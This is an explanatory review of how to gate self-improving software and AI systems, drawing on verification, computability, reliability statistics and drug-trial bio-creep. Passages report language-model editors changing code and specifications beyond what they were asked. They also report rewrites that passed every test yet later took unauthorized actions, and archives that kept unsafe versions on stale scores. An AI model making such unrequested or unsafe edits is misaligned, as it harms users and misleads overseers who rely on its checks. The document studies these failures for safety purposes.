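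Lahiri and colleagues also measured how much the comparison reduces null-pointer warnings in 127 versions of seven C programs. When the tool checked each new version alone, it gave warnings in 848 procedures across 110 versions. Comparison with the old version reduced this to 290 procedures across 50 versions. Many of the remaining warnings were false alarms. In the six smaller programs, the tool flagged 35 versions, but a slower analysis of each whole program found differential errors in only 10. The researchers unrolled each loop only twice, so these figures measure how well the comparison filters warnings and do not represent full proofs.

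The definition considers only runs that finish, so a successor that hangs on every input counts as relatively correct. Over repeated rewrites, a version that hangs can break the chain of comparisons in the way Naumann described, so a gate based on this check would need a separate proof of termination.

### Carrying assumptions from one version to the next

A product program requires the verifier to analyse both versions together. *Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) presents a method intended to work with an existing tool on a large code base. The method first analyses the old version and extracts conditions on its environment, such as what an external function must return. It then adds these conditions to the new version as assumptions, and an ordinary verifier checks the new version alone.

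The guarantee depends on the kind of condition. A sufficient condition guarantees that the old program is safe. If the new program can fail when that condition holds, it needs assumptions that the old one did not, and the researchers call this a regression. For example, suppose the old program calls $g$, stores the result in $y$ and may then assert $y>0$. A sufficient condition is that $g$ returns a positive number. If the new program subtracts 2 from $y$ before the same assertion, it can fail under that condition. A tool that only matched the text of old and new warnings might suppress the new warning, because the assertion has not changed.

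A necessary condition holds in every good run of the old program. If the new program can't fail when the necessary conditions hold, it is correct relative to the old one. Logozzo and colleagues implemented the check that uses necessary conditions, partly because useful ones are easier to compute. They attached the conditions to the start of each method and the return of each call, so the tool has to match only method names between versions, not individual lines.

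On the three largest projects in ActorFx, an open-source framework from Microsoft, the verifier gave 826 warnings for the new version alone and 226 with the inherited assumptions, a reduction of 72.6%. The researchers then removed the rest by writing 153 contracts, which took a couple of hours. On a large production code base at Microsoft, the technique removed just over half the warnings in changed methods. Both results support the claim that comparison reduces the work of specification, since the old version supplied assumptions that someone would otherwise have had to write down. But an inherited assumption may be false if the old program was wrong to rely on it. If $g$ can return a negative number, both versions may fail when it does.

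### Checking code that a language model has rewritten

Comparing versions is also useful when a language model edits a program, because the model may change more than it was asked to. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models added specifications to programs so that the VeriFast verifier could check them. The models were free to edit the code where that helped, and they changed its behaviour in 9.0% of cases. They also changed the meaning of preconditions and postconditions in 7%. An absolute check can miss such changes, particularly when the model can edit the specification as well as the program.

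*DafnyPro* (2026) gives an example from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A model was asked to supply invariants for a loop that began with $b:=a+1$ and changed the starting value to $b:=a$. DafnyPro includes a checker that catches such edits by comparing the submitted code with the original. Identical code is the strictest relation two versions can have, and it needs no proof, but requiring it is useful only when the code isn't supposed to change.

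*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to certify that restructured programs behave like the originals. The researchers started with programs that already had machine-checked proofs, restructured them, and put a certificate of equivalence for each in a separate file. They checked that none of the 458 certificates contained unproved steps or added axioms. The experiment shows that a proof of equivalence can accompany a rewrite as a separate, checkable item, but the programs came with full specifications, so it doesn't show that the method works without one. *Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) had proposed the same arrangement for compilers, in which the compiler produces a proof that its output correctly implements its input and a simple checker verifies the proof.

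Language models can also help find the conditions. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) uses such models to infer partial contracts for regression verification, the problem of proving that similar programs agree. A wrong guess does little harm if a verifier must still prove the contract, but relying on a model for the final verdict is much less dependable. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether a proposed patch was equivalent to a reference patch. Given the relevant tests, a model was right 80–87% of the time in a single call. Even an agent that could explore the code sometimes guessed what a library function did from its name.

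### When the successor is a different kind of program

All these savings depend on the two versions resembling each other. Naumann describes two programs that compute the same factorial, but the second does useful work only on every other pass through its loop. Comparing them pass by pass works poorly, so the proof has to match one pass of the first with two of the second. If the versions store data differently, someone must also supply a coupling relation, which states how the two representations correspond. In a small example from Banerjee and colleagues, the coupling relation is obvious because the old module stores a number and the new one stores its negative.

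It is not obvious how to align two neural networks with different architectures for a relational proof. They have no matching loops or variables, and nobody knows how to write down a relation between their internal states that would make a proof easy. The proof could instead treat the networks as running one after the other, but it would then need an account of what the first network computes, which is the full specification the relational method was supposed to avoid. The same may be true of two networks with the same architecture after heavy retraining, since matching parameter names don't guarantee a simple relation between the parameters' values.

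A relation between versions is easier to prove for an agent that edits only its harness. To compare two versions of a program that reads unpredictable outside input, Lahiri and colleagues give both the same arbitrary sequence of inputs, so the proof doesn't depend on what the inputs are. One could treat an unchanged language model the same way by assuming that it gives both harnesses the same reply when they send it the same prompt. A proof could then cover a rewrite of the code that stores files or calls tools, even though the model remains a black box. But if the rewrite changes the prompt, there is no reason to assume equal replies, and the versions can no longer be compared this way.

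Resemblance to the predecessor guarantees nothing on inputs that the predecessor never handled. In the controller, $p_0$ gives no answer to case 10, so refinement lets the successor answer it in any way. Results from Logozzo and colleagues suggest how large this gap can be. Their technique had no assumptions to install in methods that were new or had changed names or signatures. In the Microsoft code base, such methods produced 1,090 warnings, nearly as many as the 1,126 in changed methods before the inherited assumptions took effect. A self-improving system is meant to gain new abilities, and a proof about its predecessor's abilities doesn't limit how it uses the new ones.

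### Why no automatic gate can be exact

Computability theory limits what a gate can do, however good it is at finding proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple score to show this. Let $J(p)=1$ if program $p$, given input 0, halts and outputs 1, and let $J(p)=0$ otherwise. A gate $G(p,q)$ must always halt and return 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). It is sound if it accepts only improvements, those with $J(q)>J(p)$, and complete if it accepts all of them. Theorem 1 of the paper states that no gate is both sound and complete.

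The proof constructs a successor that does the opposite of what the gate expects. Take a predecessor $p$ that outputs 0, so $J(p)=0$. Now let $q$ be a program that, on input 0, runs the gate on the pair $(p,q)$ and responds as follows:

$$q(0)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G(p,q)=1\\ 1 & \text{if } G(p,q)=0.\end{cases}$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the 1930s, guarantees that a program like $q$, which contains a calculation about itself, exists. Since the gate always halts, it must either accept or reject $q$. If it accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

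The theorem concerns strict improvement, but the argument also covers "no worse than". If the predecessor outputs 1 and $q$ is the same as before, accepting $q$ lowers the score, while rejecting it excludes a successor that is no worse. The argument also applies to absolute specifications, because with $p$ fixed at a score of 0, "better than $p$" means "outputs 1 on input 0", which is a condition on $q$ alone. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of contract to the other.

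Moser and colleagues show that several changes to the gate don't avoid the result. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair, because a deterministic program could simulate all the coin tosses and take the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to build $q$, but the bad pair still exists. Their Theorem 2 covers a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list whenever the list contains one. The proof uses a list with one similarly contrary candidate, which outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, followed by copies of $p$.

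Theorem 3 recovers an exact gate by limiting the computation. It replaces $J$ with $J_T$, which counts only programs that output 1 within $T$ steps, and limits both the number of candidates and the time allowed to generate each one. The gate can then run every candidate for $T$ steps and return the first whose bounded score beats the predecessor's, or report that there is none. The contrary program no longer causes trouble because it would have to run the gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than $T$ steps since it simulates candidates for that long. The program therefore runs out of time and scores 0. The gate guarantees an improvement only in $J_T$, and the paper also constructs a series of accepted updates that raise a bounded score while the true score falls.

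A gate can instead keep the true score and give up completeness by accepting a successor only with a proof that $J(q)>J(p)$. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, works this way. If the proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real ones. A computer could list every pair the gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs in order, but no computer can list every true improvement. If one could, it could fix a $q$ that outputs 1 and list every program $p$ that never outputs 1 on input 0. Together with the easy list of programs that do output 1, this would solve a version of the halting problem, which is impossible. The gate can't miss only finitely many improvements, because adding those to its list by hand would make the list complete.

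In practice, a gate that demands proofs will usually reject good rewrites because of limits in the verification tool. Logozzo and colleagues examined 53 warnings that remained in four of the Microsoft projects and found that 13 reflected new assumptions in the code. The other 40 came from conditions that their tool had failed to infer or had no suitable place to attach.

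## Flaws the successor inherits

Suppose a gate had none of these limits and accepted a rewrite exactly when the successor was no worse than its predecessor. If the initial system gave a wrong answer, every successor could still give the same one, because the guarantee only rules out getting worse.

### The missing base case

A proof by induction that every version has some property $I$ needs two premises:

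- Base case: the original program $p_0$ has $I$.
- Inductive step: if $p$ has $I$ and the gate accepts $q$ as its successor, then $q$ has $I$.

If $p_t$ has $I$, so does $p_{t+1}$, because it is either $p_t$ itself, if the gate rejected the candidate, or an accepted successor, which has $I$ by the inductive step. Since $p_0$ has $I$, so does every later version.

A relative guarantee ensures only that each version is no worse than its predecessor, so flaws in the initial version $p_0$ can persist in its successors. An absolute specification $S$ makes later versions less dependent on $p_0$, because even if $p_0$ fails $S$, the first successor that the gate accepts satisfies it, and so does every version after that.

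For the controller, let $I$ be the property of giving the right answer, $a_9$, to case 9. The condition $R$ preserves $I$, since it makes each successor repeat its predecessor's answers. But $p_0$ doesn't have $I$, so the induction never starts. $R$ also preserves the property of answering case 9 with $p_0(9)$, and $p_0$ does have that one. So for every $n$,

$$p_n(9)=p_{n-1}(9)=\dots=p_0(9)\neq a_9 .$$

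Every rewrite in this chain could come with a machine-checked proof, and every proof could be correct.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found a statistical version of the same limit. They consider a safety system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and a replacement that engineers believe is no worse. Suppose the old system fails on a fraction $p_A$ of demands. If an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new one is no worse, and knows nothing else about it, its expected failure rate could be as high as

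$$1-(1-p_A)\,c .$$

If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one ($c=1$), this equals $p_A$, so the assessor can claim only that the new system is as reliable as the old one. If $p_A=0.001$ and $c=0.9$, it is about 0.1, because there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, in which case it might fail every time.

Some regulators rely on comparison with a predecessor. Littlewood and colleagues mention that the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a change to leave the railway at least as safe as before. Neither comparison would by itself remove a fault the older device or railway already had.

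### Forced, permitted and undetected flaws

A flaw can survive a rewrite because the relation requires the successor to keep it, because the relation merely permits it, or because the gate can't detect it.

If each successor must be equivalent to the controller or refine it, every successor keeps the mistake on case 9. Relative correctness and score comparisons allow the mistake but don't require it, so it persists unless a candidate repairs it and the gate selects that candidate over other acceptable ones, such as one that is only faster.

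The gate can also be at fault. If its oracle is the people who believe $p_0$'s answer to case 9, the gate will reject the repair even under a relation that permits it. If the gate's tests leave out case 9, a repaired and an unrepaired successor get the same results. Repeating the comparison at every rewrite doesn't correct either fault or add evidence about case 9, because each rewrite changes the program but not the gate.

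### The same flaw with greater consequences

A flaw that stays exactly the same can still do more harm. Let $N$ be the number of requests per day, $\theta(x)$ the share of them that are $x$, and $h(x)$ the harm done by a wrong answer to $x$. Let $w_p(x)$ be 1 if $p$ answers $x$ wrongly and 0 otherwise. The expected harm per day is

$$H(p)=N\sum_x \theta(x)\,h(x)\,w_p(x).$$

Relative correctness compares only $w_p$ and $w_q$, but a rewrite can change the other factors. Suppose the controller receives 1,000 requests a day, spread evenly across the cases, and gives 100 wrong answers to case 9. If a successor is ten times faster and people send it ten times as many requests, it gives 1,000 wrong answers a day to that case. If operators used to read each answer before acting on it and the successor acts by itself, $h(9)$ rises. The successor might also use its wrong answer to case 9 to work out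 an answer to case 10, which $p_0$ could not handle. Refinement permits any answer to case 10, so the old mistake can cause a new one there. In all three situations, the successor is no worse than $p_0$ on any input that $p_0$ answered.

A system's reliability also depends on the mix of demands it receives. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write the overall failure rate as a sum over types of demand, with each type's failure rate multiplied by how often it occurs. An unchanged system therefore becomes less reliable when it moves to a place where the difficult types are more common.

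*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reaches a similar conclusion about what agents store and reuse. Legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent keeps it longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than is justified by the conditions in which it was valid. Text that is harmless in one conversation might become dangerous once the agent turns it into a rule for using tools.

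Wider use also brings out rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 requests, but a billion requests would contain about 1,000 such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities. Its forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. A gate could include such a forecast for the successor's expected scale of use, though this would estimate absolute risk rather than compare the successor with its predecessor.

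### How agents kept unsafe programs, and how they recovered

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence on inherited flaws. The experiments used small programs that needed permission for actions such as reading a protected record, writing to a file or acting on a user's consent. A language model repeatedly rewrote each program to make it more efficient to run or easier to maintain, and was told to preserve all the permission rules. The simulated environment kept its own record of every action. By this record, a program was unsafe if it did anything unauthorized, and fully correct only if it did nothing unauthorized and completed the work it was allowed to do.

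The original programs were all correct, so the base case held here. The editors often saved money by storing the result of a permission check and reusing it until a version number changed, and this approach passed every initial test. After four rounds of rewriting, the researchers changed the environment so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere or on how a resource was classified. Someone could then withdraw permission without changing the version number, and a program that relied on its stored result would keep acting.

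This made 22 of the 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Programs edited by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All 72 original programs still worked because they checked for current permission every time. So a system can start out correct, pass every test at every rewrite, and still acquire a flaw when the standard changes.

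Whether the flaw lasted depended on how the system chose which program to run. When the editor kept revising the current program and the gate applied the new tests, the editor quickly made repairs and no history ended with an unsafe program. Some self-improving systems instead select from an archive of earlier versions, stored with their scores. When the researchers left the old scores in place, the system kept selecting unsafe programs from the archive in the same 22 histories for all six remaining rounds. In 123 of those 132 selections, a newly proposed program that passed the current tests was available.

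The same thing happened with parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which search for better programs by having language models rewrite them. In 22 of 48 histories edited by GPT, the stored scores kept the same unsafe program in place through 100 edits, although every affected archive contained a correct one. One of these unsafe programs, from the third edit, scored zero on the current tests, but its old score kept it ahead of correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. Old scores also left 12 of 24 histories unsafe when Sonnet was the editor, on a task built around Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules.

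In matched runs of 60 edits, refreshing the stored scores after edit 20 reduced the number of unsafe final programs from 22 to zero. On a separate set of more complicated event sequences, it reduced the number from 25 to three. One of the three stored a separate permission for each request but a single version number for all of them, so checking one request could make an outdated permission for another look current. The gate's tests didn't include that order of events, so rerunning them could not have revealed the flaw.

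Rejecting bad candidates also doesn't make the system safe if the current program is already unsafe. Under the gate formula in the first section, the predecessor keeps running whenever the gate rejects a successor, and Zhang and colleagues tested the same rule. In a follow-up with 198 histories, the gate rejected an unsafe current program and both proposed replacements in 346 rounds, and the unsafe program kept running each time. Qwen was the editor in 345 of these rounds and Sonnet in one. The rounds came from only nine starting programs, so they are not 346 independent failures. In a direct comparison with GPT and Sonnet as editors, there were 14 cases where every candidate had failed. Restoring the original program ended the unsafe behaviour in all 14, while keeping the current program ended it in none.

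The program the editor started from also mattered. For 42 programs that had already become unsafe, the researchers compared two starting points over six rounds. The last two rows below show how well initially correct programs handled user consent over longer runs.

| Measure | Editing the current program | Editing the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsafe, of 42 failed programs | 14 | 1 |
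| Unsafe at some point, of 72 consent histories | 61 | 63 |
| Unsafe at the end, of 72 consent histories | 48 | 7 |

About the same number of consent histories became unsafe from either starting point, but far more stayed unsafe when the editor worked from the current program. The size of the effect depends on the editor, since GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of the 42 programs from either starting point. In the consent histories where the editor worked from the current program, the program went from safe to unsafe 61 times. In 60 of those cases it also became cheaper to run, so a gate that compared only running costs would have counted the change as an improvement.

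Two methods left all 288 histories in the main study fully correct. One applied the complete test suite from the start, and the other went back to an earlier version that passed the current checks. Both cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the cost of testing, compared with 61% for cost-cutting without these protections. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the reduction in running costs saved.

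These remedies all depend on tests that correctly describe what is allowed, and restoring the original program works only if that program was sound. Returning to $p_0$ would not help the controller, because its mistake on case 9 came from $p_0$. Zhang and colleagues tested a case where a new rule made every stored version invalid, including the original. The safe choice then was to pause until a candidate passed. Of 24 such histories, 23 recovered after one round and the last after two. The rates in these experiments come from tasks built to study permission failures. On existing airline and retail customer-service tasks, the researchers found no clear increase in unauthorized actions as the agents evolved.

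### What a clean record can establish

The predecessor's record could supply the base case, since years of operation without an accident are evidence that it is safe.

A record like this can establish something, but less than one might expect about rare failures. The simplest model, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes, gives every run the same probability of failure, $f$. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $f$, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires

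$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{f}.$$

Showing a failure rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean runs, and showing one in 100 million takes about 300 million. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) conclude in *Bootstrapping confidence* that it is impractical to show that self-driving cars have an acceptably low rate of fatal accidents just by driving them and collecting statistics.

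Other evidence can reduce the number of clean runs needed. Salako and colleagues consider an assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than one in 10 billion. About 75.5 million clean runs are enough to give that assessor 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million. But the runs only raised the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so most of the assessor's confidence came from whatever justified the original 90%.

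A clean record may also mean that nobody recognized the failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists this among the pessimistic explanations that an assessor has to rule out with other evidence. For example, the controller's wrong answer to case 9 affects one request in ten when requests are spread evenly, but its record on that case is perfect because everyone believes the answer. Another ten years of operation would lengthen the record without making it more informative.

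Littlewood and colleagues show that applying a predecessor's record directly to its successor is too optimistic, even if the successor is certainly no worse. An improvement may turn a terrible program, which tests would have exposed, into a mediocre one that usually passes them. In one of their examples, the assessor expects the old system to fail about once in a thousand demands, and the new one then passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one, the expected failure rate after those tests is about 9 in a million. The worst case consistent with what the assessor knows is about 26 in a million. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions, but Salako and colleagues find this too strict, since a small change seldom makes the old evidence irrelevant.

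*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how a new aircraft type can enter service with a short record. Flight tests before certification might cover only a thousand flights, whereas aircraft of the Airbus A320 series have made over 62 million. But certification initially requires confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. This works because the aircraft type stays the same while its record grows. If an AI system rewrites itself every day, the running version has at most one day's record of its own, and it may already have millions of users.

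## Small losses that add up over many rewrites

A gate that never accepted a worse successor could pass on old flaws, but the system's score would never fall. Real gates use noisy measurements. They usually allow a small apparent loss, and they occasionally accept a successor that is worse than it looked. Both the allowed losses and the mistaken acceptances can do serious damage over many rewrites, and a remedy for one does little to prevent the other.

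### Margins and error rates

Suppose first that the gate measures scores perfectly and allows a margin $\varepsilon$, so that $J(p_{t+1})\ge J(p_t)-\varepsilon$ at every rewrite. Adding up $n$ of these inequalities gives

$$J(p_n)\ \ge\ J(p_0)-n\varepsilon .$$

If a guarantee lets each version score up to 0.2 percentage points below its predecessor, 100 rewrites can lower the score by 20 points. A loss that large requires a consistent bias, such as an editor that makes the system slightly cheaper to run and slightly less accurate each time. If good and bad changes occur at random, the gains offset many of the losses.

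Now suppose that the gate tolerates no loss but sometimes makes mistakes. Let $B_t$ be the event that decision $t$ accepts a worse successor, and let its probability be at most $d$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr(B_1\cup\dots\cup B_n)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(B_t)\ \le\ nd .$$

This is the union bound. It doesn't require the decisions to be independent, which matters because each candidate is usually an edit of a version the gate accepted earlier. If the decisions are independent and each has exactly probability $d$ of a bad acceptance, the chance of at least one is $1-(1-d)^n$. For 1,000 decisions at 0.1% each, that is 63%, while the union bound gives a trivial 100%. The 63% assumes that all 1,000 candidates are bad. If half of them are real improvements, which the gate can't wrongly accept, the chance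 drops to 39%.

$n\varepsilon$ limits how much the system can lose, while $nd$ limits only the chance that it loses anything, and one mistaken acceptance could be a disaster. If a gate allows a margin and also makes mistakes, so that each decision has probability at most $d$ of accepting a loss larger than $\varepsilon$, then with probability at least $1-nd$ the total loss after $n$ decisions is at most $n\varepsilon$. With 100 decisions, a 0.2-point margin and a 0.1% error rate, there is at least a 90% chance that the system has lost no more than 20 points. These limits apply only to the score the gate measures, so they don't bound losses in quantities nobody measures.

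Comparing every candidate with the original program reduces the bound on total loss from $n\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, however many rewrites there are. Each comparison can still be wrong, so the bound on the chance of at least one mistake remains $nd$. To keep that chance small, the gate has to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

The margin problem also arises in drug trials. When a life-saving drug already exists, it is unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so a company tests its new drug against the existing one. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new drug is worse by no more than a set margin. Some loss may be acceptable if the new drug is safer or easier to take. But the new drug may then become the standard for the next trial, and the losses could add up over several rounds until regulators approve a drug that does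 nothing. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, note that D'Agostino and colleagues had raised this concern by 2003.

A margin in a drug trial is often relative. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, required a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect compared with placebo. If $\theta_k$ is the effect of the $k$th drug, the rule is $\theta_{k+1}>\theta_k/2$, so a chain of $n$ approvals guarantees only

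$$\theta_n>\theta_0/2^n .$$

Unlike $n\varepsilon$, the permitted loss can never exceed the whole effect, but three approvals can remove seven-eighths of it. In the simulations, patients on placebo had medical events at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. After three drugs that each barely passed, the placebo rate would be about 1.05 times the rate on the newest drug.

Their simulations suggest that bio-creep is rare except when the "constancy assumption" fails, meaning that a drug's effect changes from one trial to the next. Each run consisted of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and they repeated every combination of settings 1,000 times. In one version, the share of patients who could respond to any of the drugs fell from 95% to 45% over the series. When fewer patients can respond, the results of an effective drug and a useless one are more alike,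 so the useless one passes more easily. Later trials have no placebo group to reveal the change.

This is only partly reassuring. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted only approvals of drugs that had no effect or did harm, so they would not have counted a series that lost half its benefit. In most of their simulations, they also compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect, not the latest one. A self-modifying system that always compares a new version with the latest one doesn't have that protection.

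Gladstone and Vach examined the margins that researchers had chosen in 174 non-inferiority trials. For trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin was 10 percentage points. They simulated 10,000 similar trials for each real one and calculated what share of the treatments that passed were truly worse than the standard. Under the assumption that 69% of treatments entering trials are worse, the median share was 56%. Under the more optimistic assumption that half are worse, the average share was 36%. Such trials would therefore filter out some inferior treatments but let many through. The calculation concerns single trials and doesn't show that any field of medicine has declined through a chain of them.

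Anything that makes two treatments look alike makes non-inferiority easier to show. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Software has a similar problem when most test tasks don't use the part that changed. If a rewrite affects a tool that the agent uses on 1% of tasks, and the margin is 0.2 percentage points on the overall score, the agent can fail an extra 20% of the tasks that use the tool and still pass.

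As a remedy in migraine drug trials, *A victim of its own progress* proposes basing the margin partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, not only on its result in a later head-to-head trial. The equivalent for software is to keep an old version and continue comparing new versions with it.

### Moving and fixed baselines for medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outlined a way for makers of medical software to update machine-learning models after approval without a separate review each time. The maker would state in advance what it expected to change and how it would check each change. The FDA's discussion paper did not specify a design for this checking procedure, or gate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) compared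 several designs.

The simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. It is scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than 5 points on either score and improves at least one.

Requiring each update to improve something doesn't prevent bio-creep. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row leave the software 1.25 points worse on both scores.

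Feng and colleagues' Reset policy tests each candidate against the latest approved version, so the baseline moves. Their Baseline policy tests each candidate against the original version, so the baseline stays fixed. Two other policies, BAC and BABR, test each candidate against every version approved so far. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final version in two simulations. Specificity was nearly the same.

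| Policy | Candidate must be acceptable compared with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | (no updates) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Reset | latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | every approved version | 0.777 | 0.799 |

When proposals slowly got worse, the moving baseline lost about 7 points and the fixed one less than 1. The ranking reversed when proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then the software was much better than the original, so the fixed baseline accepted large drops as long as the result was still acceptable compared with the original. It approved about 42 updates and performed much like a policy of accepting everything, while the moving baseline kept most of the gains.

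A fixed baseline thus guarantees that the system never falls far below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements. Comparison with every approved version does both. If the gate makes no mistakes, each score satisfies

$$J(p_n)\ \ge\ \max_{i<n}J(p_i)-\varepsilon ,$$

so no version is ever more than one margin below the best so far. This is why BAC and BABR did well in both columns. They require the maker to keep every approved version in working order, though for a single score it would be enough to keep the best one.

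BAC and BABR also limit mistakes, and are named after the two error rates they control. The "bad approval count" is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time steps. An approval is bad if the approved version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The simulations used a window of 15 steps and a limit of 0.2.

To stay within the limit, BAC assigns each candidate an error level, and the levels of all the tests in the window add up to at most 0.2. It compares the candidate with approved versions from the oldest to the newest and stops as soon as the candidate fails to show that it is acceptable. A bad candidate is unacceptable compared with at least one of these versions. BAC can approve it only by getting the first such comparison wrong, so making more comparisons doesn't raise the chance of approving a bad candidate.

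BABR controls "bad approval and benchmark ratios". A benchmark is an approved version that has also been shown to be better than the previous benchmark on at least one score and no worse on the other. The first ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the second divides the number of bad benchmarks by the same amount. A company that keeps making real improvements is therefore allowed more errors. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals in the denominator because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

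This protection slows improvement somewhat. When every proposal improved both scores by 4 points, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 0.753 under BAC, 0.771 under the moving baseline and 0.790 under the policy that accepted everything. All three policies ended at about the same level. With only 50 runs of each simulation, small differences between policies mean little.

A changing patient population was a worse problem. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, bad updates looked good when tested. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original software at the same time. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either method.

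BAC can keep approving updates because a test stops counting against the limit once it leaves the window. With an infinite window, the gate would use up its allowance and never regain any, which statisticians call alpha-death. The window prevents this, but the total number of mistakes can keep growing over the product's life. Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy of this kind could control errors indefinitely without sacrificing a lot of performance. They suggested that human experts might do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the gate.

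### One error budget for the whole sequence

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, chose the infinite window. Their version of the Gödel machine replaces its proofs of improvement with a statistical test and limits the chance that the system *ever* accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement. They have revised the paper since its first release in October 2025, and the current version goes through one attempt in roughly these steps:

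1. The system proposes a successor by any method and may screen it on development data.
2. The gate freezes the predecessor, the successor, the scoring rule and the test, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
3. It reserves an error level $\alpha_k$ for this attempt, the $k$th.
4. It runs both programs on the same newly sampled tasks and accepts the successor only if the test shows an improvement at level $\alpha_k$.
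5. It records the result. A failed attempt uses up its share of the budget just as a successful one does.

The levels must add up to no more than a total budget $\delta$. For a budget of 5% and no limit on the number of attempts, one choice is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} .$$

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, so the total never exceeds 5%.

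Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$th candidate is no better than the current program, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The test must satisfy one condition: given everything that happened before the new data arrived, if $H_k$ is true then the chance of $A_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. Theorem 1 of the paper then states that

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Big)\ \le\ \delta .$$

Once the gate has frozen both programs, $H_k$ is either true or false, even though nobody knows which. If it is true, the gate wrongly accepts with probability at most $\alpha_k$. If it is false, the gate can't make this mistake. Averaging over all possible histories gives $\Pr(H_k\cap A_k)\le\alpha_k$ for the schedule above. By the union bound, the probability of any bad acceptance is at most $\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots$, which is at most $\delta$. The bound $nd$ grew without limit because every decision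 had the same error rate, but here the rates shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite.

Because the test requires a real improvement, it also leaves no margin for small losses that could add up. If the scoring rule and task distribution stay the same, then with probability at least 95% the expected score never falls. The disadvantage is that an equally accurate and much cheaper successor does not count as an improvement unless the score includes cost.

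The theorem also requires fresh evidence, because an editor that has seen the confirmation tasks can produce a successor that does well only on those tasks. The gate can reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample after freezing the candidate, but the guarantee then covers only the score on that pool.

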